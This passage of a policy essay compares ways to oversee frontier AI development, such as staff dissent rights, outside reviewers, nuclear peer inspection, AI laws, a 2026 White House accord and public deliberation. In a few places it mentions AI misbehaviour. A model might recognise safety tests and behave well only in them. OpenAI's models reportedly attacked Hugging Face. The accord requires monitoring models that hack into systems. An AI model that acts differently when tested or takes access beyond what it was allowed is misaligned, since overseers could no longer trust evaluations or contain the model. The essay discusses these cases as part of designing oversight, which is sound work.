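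Contracts can silence people whom the law would protect. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year over safety concerns, refused to sign. After the practice became public, OpenAI dropped it and released former staff from the agreements. SB 53 forbids contracts that block the reports it protects, but companies can still restrict much public criticism. In its 2025 safety policy, Anthropic went further and promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

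These protections make it safer to speak, but they would have done little about the main problem in the three cases, because the dissenters did speak. Retaliation still matters because it can silence people who see it happen to others. Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, after he told investigators about the engineers' objections. It restored him when members of Congress threatened the company's contracts. McDonald then led the redesign of the joint, so protecting him also improved the shuttle.

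### Giving objections a place in the decision

A company can require each responsible specialist to record a view before an important step, such as resuming a halted test or first using a model internally. Anyone who objects would give a reason, and the person deciding would have to reply in writing. This would probably have helped most in 1986. The engineers' names and objections would have reached the launch officials along with Thiokol's recommendation. Bob Ebeling, another engineer, would also have had to record his view. He shared Boisjoly's fears but did not confront management that night, and said ten years later that he should have done more. NASA has since adopted a procedure that lets people who disagree take the dispute to higher management.

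Recording dissent is less useful when the person deciding has already heard the objection. Bard put his objection in writing, and Truman still went ahead. At OpenAI, a written reply would at least have recorded which executive decided to favour the release date, and the board could have asked about it later.

Staff should also be able to take a rejected objection to the board without a manager's permission. The directors would need a technical adviser who does not report to the chief executive, because otherwise they would have to ask the managers who rejected the objection whether it has merit. They would also need a deadline for replying that suits the danger. A reply within 48 hours would be reasonable for an objection to a test already in progress, whereas an objection to how the company stores its code could wait a few weeks.

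The Brookings paper suggested that staff could press for an elected board representative or a works council, a body of employees that management has to consult. The events of 1945 are a good argument for this. Officials treated a panel they had appointed as the voice of the scientists. An elected representative would have had to report that most of the scientists polled in Chicago wanted a demonstration of the bomb and another chance for Japan to surrender.

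German companies with more than 2,000 employees give half the seats on their supervisory boards to staff representatives, although the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties. Such a board does not guarantee honesty, since Volkswagen had one while it was cheating on emissions tests. A representative can raise only what staff know and are willing to report, so the role would work best alongside protected reporting.

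Researchers can resign without anyone's approval, but they then lose the chance to object from inside, where objections are most useful. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb. The army told him not to discuss his reasons with colleagues, and the work went on without him. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, was free to write publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Outsiders learned something useful from his statement about the pressures in the industry, but it did not stop the tests that summer. Resigning probably has the most effect when several people leave together and say why.

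### The case against strong dissent rights

Leaks are a serious worry, because a company that shows more people its plans so that they can object also gives spies and rivals more chances to learn them. In October 2026 federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne, a court filing also describes him using an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Official channels for dissent can leak too. In 2017 about 1,000 American diplomats signed an internal protest against President Trump's travel ban, and it quickly reached the press.

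But a right to object does not require access to everything. An engineer who hasn't seen the model's weights can still report a badly monitored test to a director or regulator cleared to receive secrets. Ignoring people can also cause leaks. A newspaper obtained the two employees' emails after the executives had rejected their advice.

The more difficult objection is that vetoes cause delay. Suppose 20 people can each veto a decision, and each has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm. If their mistakes are independent, they will wrongly stop about a third of all decisions. Requiring three objectors cuts this to less than 1%, but only one person may be in a position to see a real problem. A better arrangement lets any one person stop a dangerous activity for a day and requires a small group to agree to extend the halt. Delaying the Challenger launch by a day in 1986, for example, would have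 done NASA very little harm.

The Brookings piece responds that companies which share power with their staff can work faster, but it offers little evidence, and its author has an interest in the question as an investor in AI. German data provide better support. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after a 1994 law removed staff representatives from the boards of some new firms. They found no sign that the representatives had reduced profits, and companies with representatives invested more. Most of those firms were not racing to release a product within months, so the result may not apply to frontier AI.

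Staff can also form factions, which will not always favour caution. Employees own shares that may rise in value when a model comes out on time, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power to reverse a board decision. An elected representative might therefore press for a faster release. Companies can reduce this risk by giving staff the power to start a review or a short halt, but not to overrule one. Even a representative with no shares would speak for the people who build the model, and most of the people a bad decision would harm work elsewhere.

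## Appointing outside reviewers

Outside reviewers have no release date to meet and, ideally, own no shares in the company they review. But they usually depend on that company for most of their information. Whoever sets up a review has to decide who appoints the reviewers, what they may see, when they see it and whether they can stop the work. A bad choice on one of these can make the others ineffective. Reviewers with full access can do little if they arrive after the work is finished, and a panel with the power to halt a training run may never use it if the company picked its members.

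Biosecurity, medicine and nuclear power have made these choices differently, and each field has had time to find out what went wrong.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling his version "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The groups sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. US officials then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish them.

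The board could only give advice. In December 2011 it voted unanimously against full publication, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, and recommended leaving out the details needed to repeat the experiments. In January Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium on work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, reports that they repeatedly extended the moratorium before ending it after a year.

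After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The NSABB met again in late March to consider revised papers. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications.

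The majority now thought that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and that the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority concluded from the same paper that Fouchier's modified viruses appeared to be as harmful as the original strain. They doubted that surveillance was good enough to make much use of the findings.

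The reversal also had a practical reason. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction could not work because no good international system existed for passing the missing details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. The board should probably have found this out before it recommended redaction.

It is reasonable to change one's mind in response to new evidence, but much of the board's new evidence came from the scientists whose papers it was reviewing, and the board had no laboratory in which to check it. After two days of presentations and discussion with the researchers, its members still disagreed about how dangerous one of the viruses was.

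The larger problem was that the board saw the papers only after the viruses existed and could have escaped, whatever the journals printed. The board wrote that someone should identify such risks early in the research, and in 2007 it had proposed a system for doing so. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the board was still waiting for an official response in late 2011. An AI review that begins only when a model is ready for release has much the same weakness.

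#### Moving the review to before the experiment

In 2013 the US health department began reviewing certain experiments that could make H5N1 spread between mammals before funding them. Officials above the agency that wanted to fund the work had to approve it. The proposed virus also had to be one that could arise naturally. Epstein calls this second requirement the "No Blue Sky" principle, because it stops researchers from building a disease that would probably never have existed without them.

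The following year, US government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more harmful or transmissible. The health department lifted its own pause in December 2017, when it adopted a broader review covering experiments that might make any pathogen likely to cause a pandemic.

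This dealt with the timing, but hardly any research reached the reviewers. Epstein counts four proposals in about seven years. The reviewers approved two with changes, the third received funding only for its less dangerous parts, and the fourth did not get approval. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered the question said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work was escaping review.

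One difficulty is that somebody has to decide whether a proposal needs review at all. NIH decided that a grant it had made for coronavirus research in Wuhan did not need review. Epstein thinks NIH was within its rights, given how much judgement the rules required. But an agency that has already chosen to fund a project is poorly placed to make that decision. AI companies have the same conflict of interest when they apply their own capability thresholds.

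In May 2025 President Trump ordered stricter rules for high-risk life sciences research, to be issued within a few months. Reason (2025) found in September that the deadlines had passed with no new rules. The new policy came out in July 2026. It bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and creates an independent third-party review body (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). This one body is to serve all federal agencies, which had 90 days to set it up (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026).

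Using a single review body separates the reviewers from the agencies that want to fund the work, but scientists and their institutions are still responsible for identifying potentially dangerous experiments. The policy also covers only federally funded research, so fifteen years after the ferret experiments, a privately funded laboratory could still do similar work without this review. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy leaves most purely computational work outside the ban, even the design of new organisms.

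### Boards that watch clinical trials

In medicine, outside reviewers monitor some experiments while they are running. In a large drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors usually know who is taking the new drug and who is taking a placebo. A data monitoring board, typically a few physicians and at least one statistician with no other role in the trial, receives the results for each group at set intervals. The doctors running the trial don't see these results, so they can't lose confidence in one treatment or steer patients towards the other because of them. The sponsor, which is the company or agency paying for the trial, usually appoints the board under a written charter that sets out when it meets and what would justify stopping. The board only makes recommendations, but sponsors nearly always follow them.

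One such board prevented many deaths in 1989. Doctors had been giving the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were a sign of danger. A trial to confirm the benefit stopped early when its monitoring board saw more deaths among patients taking the drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. No single doctor could have noticed the difference, since each saw only some of the patients and didn't know who was taking the drugs.

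#### Why looking five times causes false alarms

A board that looks repeatedly at growing data has more chances to be misled by luck. Statisticians often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the board checks the results each time another fifth of the patients finishes. Let *X₁* to *X₅* be the differences between the treatment groups in each fifth, scaled so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After *k* looks, the test statistic is *Zₖ = (X₁ + … + Xₖ)/√k*. An unadjusted rule stops the trial whenever *Zₖ* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which has a 5% chance at any one look.

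If the five looks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But each look includes all the earlier data. The correlation between *Zⱼ* and a later *Zₖ* is *√(j/k)*, so the fourth and fifth looks have a correlation of 0.89 and tend to give false alarms together. With this overlap, the total chance is about 14%, as the statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated in 1969. That is still nearly three times the 5% the trial's designers thought they were accepting.

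In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed stopping only if *Zₖ* is at least *2.04 × √(5/k)* in either direction. This sets the same threshold of 4.56 for the running total *Sₖ* at every look. Chance rarely produces a total that large early on, because few patients have contributed to it.

| Look | Share of patients finished | *Z* needed to stop | Chance of a result this extreme at that look if the drug does nothing |
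|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Together these limits keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% and let the board stop early if the evidence is overwhelming. They raise the *Z* needed at the final look only slightly, from 1.96 to 2.04.

#### Which error matters during a training run

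An outside board could monitor a training run by testing the model at set points, under rules agreed with the company beforehand. The researchers who design the training should not see the board's test questions, because they might train the model to pass them, even unintentionally.

Copying the O'Brien–Fleming limits directly would be a mistake, because they are designed mainly to avoid declaring that a useless drug works. During a training run, missing a real danger is the worse error, and a board following these limits would, at the first look, ignore any warning that chance could produce more than once in 200,000 times. Many clinical trials already require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

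For a training run, strict limits should apply to the results that allow work to continue. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the company gets five tries, each with fresh questions, the model has about a 23% chance of passing at least once. One failed test should therefore be enough to pause the run, and a later pass should not cancel the failure unless someone has explained why the model failed.

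Such a rule would cause more false alarms. Five independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would wrongly pause about 23% of safe runs at least once. If each pause lasts a day or two while the board investigates, the delay is modest for a process that takes months.

The comparison with clinical trials has limits. Deaths are easy to count, but researchers disagree about what shows that a model could help someone build a weapon. Repeated testing helps only if the tests fail for different reasons. If each test independently misses a danger half the time, all five tests in a set will miss it about 3% of the time. But if the model recognises tests and behaves well in them, all five may miss the danger for the same reason. Stopping a trial protects the remaining patients, whereas stopping a training run leaves a partly trained model that someone still has to secure.

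### Inspectors from other nuclear plants

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, without serious damage, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. By the end of the year, the US companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another.

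About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends roughly two weeks at a site. They watch operators work, interview staff and look at maintenance. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, which encourages staff to speak frankly. But the industry's chief executives learn one another's ratings at an annual meeting, where a chief executive with a bad rating has to face the people whose opinion probably matters most to him.

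#### Why the companies cared about each other's plants

Besides embarrassment, reactor owners had to worry about the consequences of one another's accidents. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the industry *Hostages of Each Other*. Under a nuclear liability law that Congress amended in 1975, a serious accident at any US reactor can oblige the owners of all the others to help pay for the damage. Each owner's maximum share was at first $5 million per reactor. Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988, and it is now more than $150 million. The companies also insure much of their property through an insurer they own together, which considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. They also had reason to fear that another accident would turn the public against every plant.

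INPO still could not close a plant. It had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner that the company's reopening plan did not deal with failures at the top of the company, and the chairman and president both left in 1988. INPO was much more persuasive once the regulator had closed the plant and the owner was losing money every day.

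Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a rough sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably helped, but the regulator also tightened its rules in those years, and plants had commercial reasons to run more reliably. INPO's peer inspectors and the regulator both missed serious damage at the Ohio plant, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's thick steel lid.

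Frontier AI companies could lend one another inspectors, but they lack the conditions that made this work for nuclear companies. Most nuclear companies then sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by sharing what they knew, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their training methods. AI companies also don't pay for one another's accidents. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI loses, its rivals will owe nothing and may gain customers.

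A law could make developers share liability for catastrophes. If six developers each owed up to $1 billion after a catastrophe caused by any one of them, each would have a strong reason to ask how well the other five monitored their models, and to support an inspectorate that could find out. The developer at fault should pay first, from its own insurance and assets, because otherwise a careless company could leave most of the bill to its competitors.

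### Who reviews frontier AI now

The best-known independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models when a company invites them. The company decides which version they test, for how long, and how much they learn about the model's training. METR received early versions of OpenAI's o3 model about three weeks before the release in April 2025, too late for its results to influence much of the training. It had better access when it reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR saw passages that the company had removed from the public version, and published its disagreements with parts of the argument. METR does not take payment from companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to models and computing credits. Its main weakness is that a company can stop inviting it.

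Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department. Their staff can work with classified information, which helps them judge whether a model's answers about weapons would be useful. But both bodies get access to models mainly through voluntary agreements, and neither can forbid a release.

#### What the laws require

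California's SB 53 does not require outside review. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which may be none. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, but the state has nobody inside the company to check the company's assessment.

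New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's act. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's.

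The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models they sell in the EU, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. The code calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, appoint its own experts to examine it, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and order a model off the European market.

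These are real powers, but they mostly take effect late. Ordering a company to withdraw a model does not retrieve weights it has already published, and may do little about a model the company uses only in its own offices in California. The second exception could also become a large loophole, since qualified evaluators are scarce and each company judges for itself how hard it has looked for one.

#### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

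On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump published as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
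2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The document creates no legal duties and sets no penalty, though it says that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as making industry self-regulation the official American response to a series of safety failures. Basu also reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

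Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the accord's measures. The voluntary pledge in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) included outside testing for biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI's models still attacked Hugging Face three years later. The accord's most useful addition is probably the board committee, because auditors can report findings to it that management would rather ignore.

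The third layer depends on what "independent" means, and the document does not define it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One company might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the largest risks. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but readers can confirm from the document itself that the definition is missing.

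In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the commitment a positive step in many ways. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. The history of INPO mostly supports Pascal, since financial liability and a regulator reinforced peer pressure. It also suggests that a voluntary body can become useful if a government later adds liability and a regulator.

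| Review | What reviewers can see | When | Who chooses them | Power to stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biosecurity board, 2011–2012 | Papers, the authors' answers and secret briefings | After the experiments | Government | None |
| US health department's pathogen review, from 2017 | Proposals that the funding agency passes on | Before the experiments | Government | Can block the department's funding |
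| Clinical monitoring board | Interim results that the investigators cannot see | At set points during the trial | Usually the sponsor, under a charter | Formally advisory, but sponsors nearly always comply |
| INPO | Nearly everything at the plant | About every two years | The industry as a whole | None, but insurers and the regulator can act |
| Independent AI evaluators | What the company offers | Usually just before release | The company | None |
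| Government AI institutes | What the company agrees to | Often before release | Government | None |
| SB 53 | State officials see the company's summaries | At release, after incidents and about every three months | The company, if it uses reviewers at all | None, but the state can seek fines |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | State officials see the company's reports | At release and after incidents | The company, if it uses reviewers at all | None, but the state can seek fines |
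| EU AI Act and code | Enough to test the model; the Commission can demand more | Mostly around release | The company, though the Commission can send its own experts | The Commission can order a model off the market |
| Joint Commitment | Unspecified | Unspecified for the external auditor | The company | None |

None of the AI arrangements gives outsiders what a clinical monitoring board has: regular access to results during the work and a preset rule for when to stop.

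### Experts who come from the companies

Trump explained relying on self-policing by saying that models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. He has a point, because most people who could spot a subtle fault in a training run have worked at a frontier company, still own shares in one, or hope to work for one later. A panel that excluded all of them might be independent but miss nearly all such faults.

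A review is useful only if the reviewers find problems and report them. Suppose a reviewer with close ties to the industry would find 80% of serious faults but report only half of those, perhaps because the rest seem too awkward to raise. The company would then learn of 40% of the faults. A less experienced outsider who found 50% and reported 95% of those would report about 48%. If the two worked together, missed faults independently, and the insider told the outsider everything, they would find 90% between them and the outsider would report about 86% of all serious faults. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the case for mixed teams in which industry experts do much of the searching and someone with nothing to lose by reporting faults writes the report.

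Who pays the reviewers also matters, and there is good evidence for this from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested different rules for the auditors of some factories. The organisers assigned these auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck a sample of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

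Measuring smoke is easier than judging a frontier model, so the result may not fully apply to AI. But the auditors had the same skills under both sets of rules, which suggests that much of the problem was how factories hired and paid them. AI developers could pay a levy into a fund that a public body would use to assign evaluators, so that companies no longer chose their own. There may be too few qualified teams for fully random assignment, but even picking at random from three would make it harder for a company to reward a lenient one.

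Reviewers who come from the companies should sell their shares before they start and wait, perhaps for a year, before taking a job with a company they have examined. A longer wait would be safer but would discourage the best candidates, who can earn millions of dollars elsewhere. The review body would have to pay well by public standards, and it could also borrow staff from one developer to examine another, as INPO does. In AI, borrowed staff could take trade secrets back to their employer, so they might examine safety tests and monitoring but not the methods that make a model more capable.

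Reviewers who have spent their careers building these systems may still assume, even after selling their shares, that the work should go on and that each problem has a technical fix. Most of the biosecurity board's voting members were from outside flu research, and a third of those who voted on Fouchier's paper still opposed its publication. A panel of only flu researchers might well have been closer to unanimous in favour, since 39 of them had just signed a statement defending the work. Statisticians, security specialists and accident investigators from other industries know less about training a model, but they can recognise a weak argument or a missing record and have less reason to excuse it.

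## Asking the public

Outside reviewers can judge how dangerous a model is likely to be, but how much danger people should accept in return for better medicines or cheaper software depends on what those people value.

### Why skill does not give a right to decide

A surgeon may know that an operation would help a patient, but she cannot operate on a competent adult who refuses, even one who knows nothing about surgery. The philosopher David Estlund has made the same point about politics, where someone can be right about what to do without having authority over the people affected.

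A right to decide for others can come from giving them a say, directly or through representatives. It can come from a fair and open procedure, which lets those who lose see that nobody rigged the decision. It can also come from good results. The political scientists Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt call these input, throughput and output legitimacy.

AI companies mostly justify their decisions by pointing to results, such as cures and economic growth. Results are the weakest basis for a decision that could go catastrophically wrong, because nobody knows them when the company decides, and people cannot withdraw their trust in time if the results are bad. A vote is not enough by itself either, because even a referendum that gives everyone a say can be unfair if the government words the question to get the answer it wants.

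### The argument from exposure to risk

The case for giving the public a say in frontier training rests on five premises:

1. Training and using frontier models exposes people outside the companies to a risk of serious harm.
2. Most of these people have not agreed to the risk, and they cannot avoid it by declining to use the models.
3. How much risk is worth taking, and for which benefits, is partly a question of values, and technical skill gives nobody special authority on values.
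4. Nobody may impose a serious, unavoidable risk on others without their consent or a fair substitute for it.
5. Billions of people cannot each give or refuse consent, and the fairest available substitute is a say in a collective decision.

The people exposed should therefore have a say in how much risk developers may take and on what terms, though not necessarily in how engineers write the code.

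The companies accept some of these premises. Anthropic has told investors that its technology could pose catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that even a more intelligent model would not settle which tradeoffs between values are right. The fourth premise is easier to dispute, since drivers put pedestrians at risk every day without asking them. But drivers must obey traffic laws that pedestrians can help change by voting, so driving is closer to an example of a fair substitute than an exception.

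#### Ignorance, urgency and borders

One objection, which Arthur Compton made about the Chicago reactor, is that laypeople cannot judge technical hazards. This is a good reason not to run a snap poll on how to score a chain of thought, but a weaker reason not to ask people who have had time to learn. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) describes how Taiwan's government recruited 447 people through a text-message lottery in 2024 to discuss fraudulent investment adverts that used deepfakes. Many first wanted to force platforms to reveal how their algorithms worked, but that idea lost 27.5 points of support once participants had considered its pros and cons. Almost 90% backed making platforms detect and label AI-generated content, and within months the government wrote their concerns into law.

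Others object that there is no time to consult anyone while the United States is racing China. Stanger replies that a democracy cannot beat China at centralising power and should rely on pluralism instead. She may be right in the long run, but her argument does not help a government that has a week to decide. A better reply is that most of the questions about values are foreseeable, so the public can help set limits in advance. In an emergency, officials can act within those limits and explain themselves afterwards.

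Borders are the hardest problem because a model can harm people anywhere and no institution represents everyone. The work may also move if one country sets strict limits. Britain's committee on embryo research, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Its *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Department of Health & Social Security, 1984) argued that countries should form their own views first and then look for a common approach. That worked fairly well for embryos, which stay in the laboratory, but it works less well for AI because people in Kenya or Peru would have no vote in an American decision that could affect them. Still, an American legislature would represent far more of the people at risk than a company's board does.

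### The Cambridge board

In 1976 Harvard University was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments that needed P3 containment, the second-strictest level in the federal guidelines. Scientists disagreed about whether such work was safe in a crowded city. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two packed hearings, on 23 June and 7 July. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment, and for a board to study the question.

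James Sullivan, the city manager, explained in a letter dated 6 August (City of Cambridge, 1976) how he had chosen the board. He had considered a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also considered a panel of biologists, but rejected it because the biologists were the ones who disagreed, and he doubted he could find any without a settled view.

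Instead he appointed residents from different parts of the city. They included a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a nurse who was also a social worker, a former city councillor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, was chairman by the time the board reported.

Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its members received the federal guidelines and a large amount of material from both sides. They spent more than 100 hours on the question over about four months, and at one point had scientists from the two sides argue in front of them as if in court.

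#### What the board changed

In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines, with extra conditions. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, thought the most important condition was probably that every P3 experiment must also use weakened bacteria meeting at least the EK2 standard. The Cambridge rule therefore barred some experiments that the federal guidelines allowed, such as putting purified bird DNA into ordinary laboratory bacteria in a P3 laboratory.

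The board had found the idea in a University of Michigan study. Hayes said it added a precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher". The biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, had only one reservation, that the combination was strict enough for P4 experiments. He and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, both praised the board's work.

In February the council turned the recommendations into law. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Mayor Alfred Vellucci first proposed banning the research completely. When that failed, he joined the other eight councillors in a unanimous vote but filed an affidavit recording that he still objected. Another councillor, Barbara Ackermann, argued that a ban would not work because scientists would do the experiments "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

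The new law banned experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment and created a five-member city committee to oversee the rest. According to the National Library of Medicine, the universities' own safety committees also had to include laboratory technicians, and workers had to have safety training. In October 1978 the city's committee inspected Harvard's new laboratory and questioned its staff about accidents and waste. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that Harvard was still waiting for the committee's decision more than two years after announcing its plans for the laboratory.

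The process had flaws. One official chose all the members, and their task covered safety but not whether genetic engineering was desirable. The danger also turned out to be very small, so the extra conditions may not have prevented any harm. But they did change what scientists could do, and that change is easy to trace to the board. The delay to research was modest, since Harvard's laboratory would not have been ready before May 1977 anyway, although some of MIT's laboratories stood idle. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the rules evidently did not drive the field away.

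### Warnock's 14 days

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. IVF left doctors with spare embryos, which scientists wanted to study. In July 1982 the government appointed Warnock and 15 others to recommend a policy. The committee included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and one developmental biologist, Anne McLaren. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) reports that the committee considered evidence from about 300 experts and organisations, as well as 695 letters and submissions from the public. The committee never published this evidence, so nobody can tell how much the letters mattered.

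People who thought an embryo had the same right to life as a child wanted a ban on embryo research. Others saw an embryo as a cluster of cells. The committee decided it could not settle when a person begins to exist, and asked how an embryo should be treated. It proposed allowing licensed research for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making it a crime to continue for longer.

McLaren had suggested using the primitive streak, a line that appears in the embryo at around day 15, as a biological marker for the limit. After this an embryo can no longer split into twins, so it is arguably the point at which a single individual begins to develop. But other limits were defensible. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system starts to form, while some groups wanted to stop before the embryo would normally implant in the womb. The committee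 admitted that no stage was biologically decisive, but it chose a precise limit because it thought the public needed one.

The committee was also divided. Three members opposed all research on embryos and four more opposed creating embryos for research, which left nine of the 16 in favour of the full proposal. Parliament could easily have rejected the proposal. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, but it ran out of time. In 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow the research, and the 14-day limit became law.

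#### Why an arbitrary line lasted

A limit of 14 days is easy to follow and enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock's defence that "everyone can count up to 14". A rule against research on embryos that had "become persons" would have led to endless disputes. The limit also gave each side something, since scientists could work legally and opponents knew the work would stop somewhere. More than a dozen countries put the same limit into law.

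It also hardly restricted scientists for its first 26 years, because they could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. The ethicist Anna Smajdor, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, therefore doubts that it was ever a moral constraint. She thinks it may have been only a symbol that some things were off limits.

Smajdor's criticism is fair up to 2016, when a British team and an American team kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. Both stopped by day 14. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* explains that the British team had to obey the law, while the American team was respecting an international norm. The rule had been easy to keep for decades, but it had apparently become strong enough to restrain researchers it did not legally bind.

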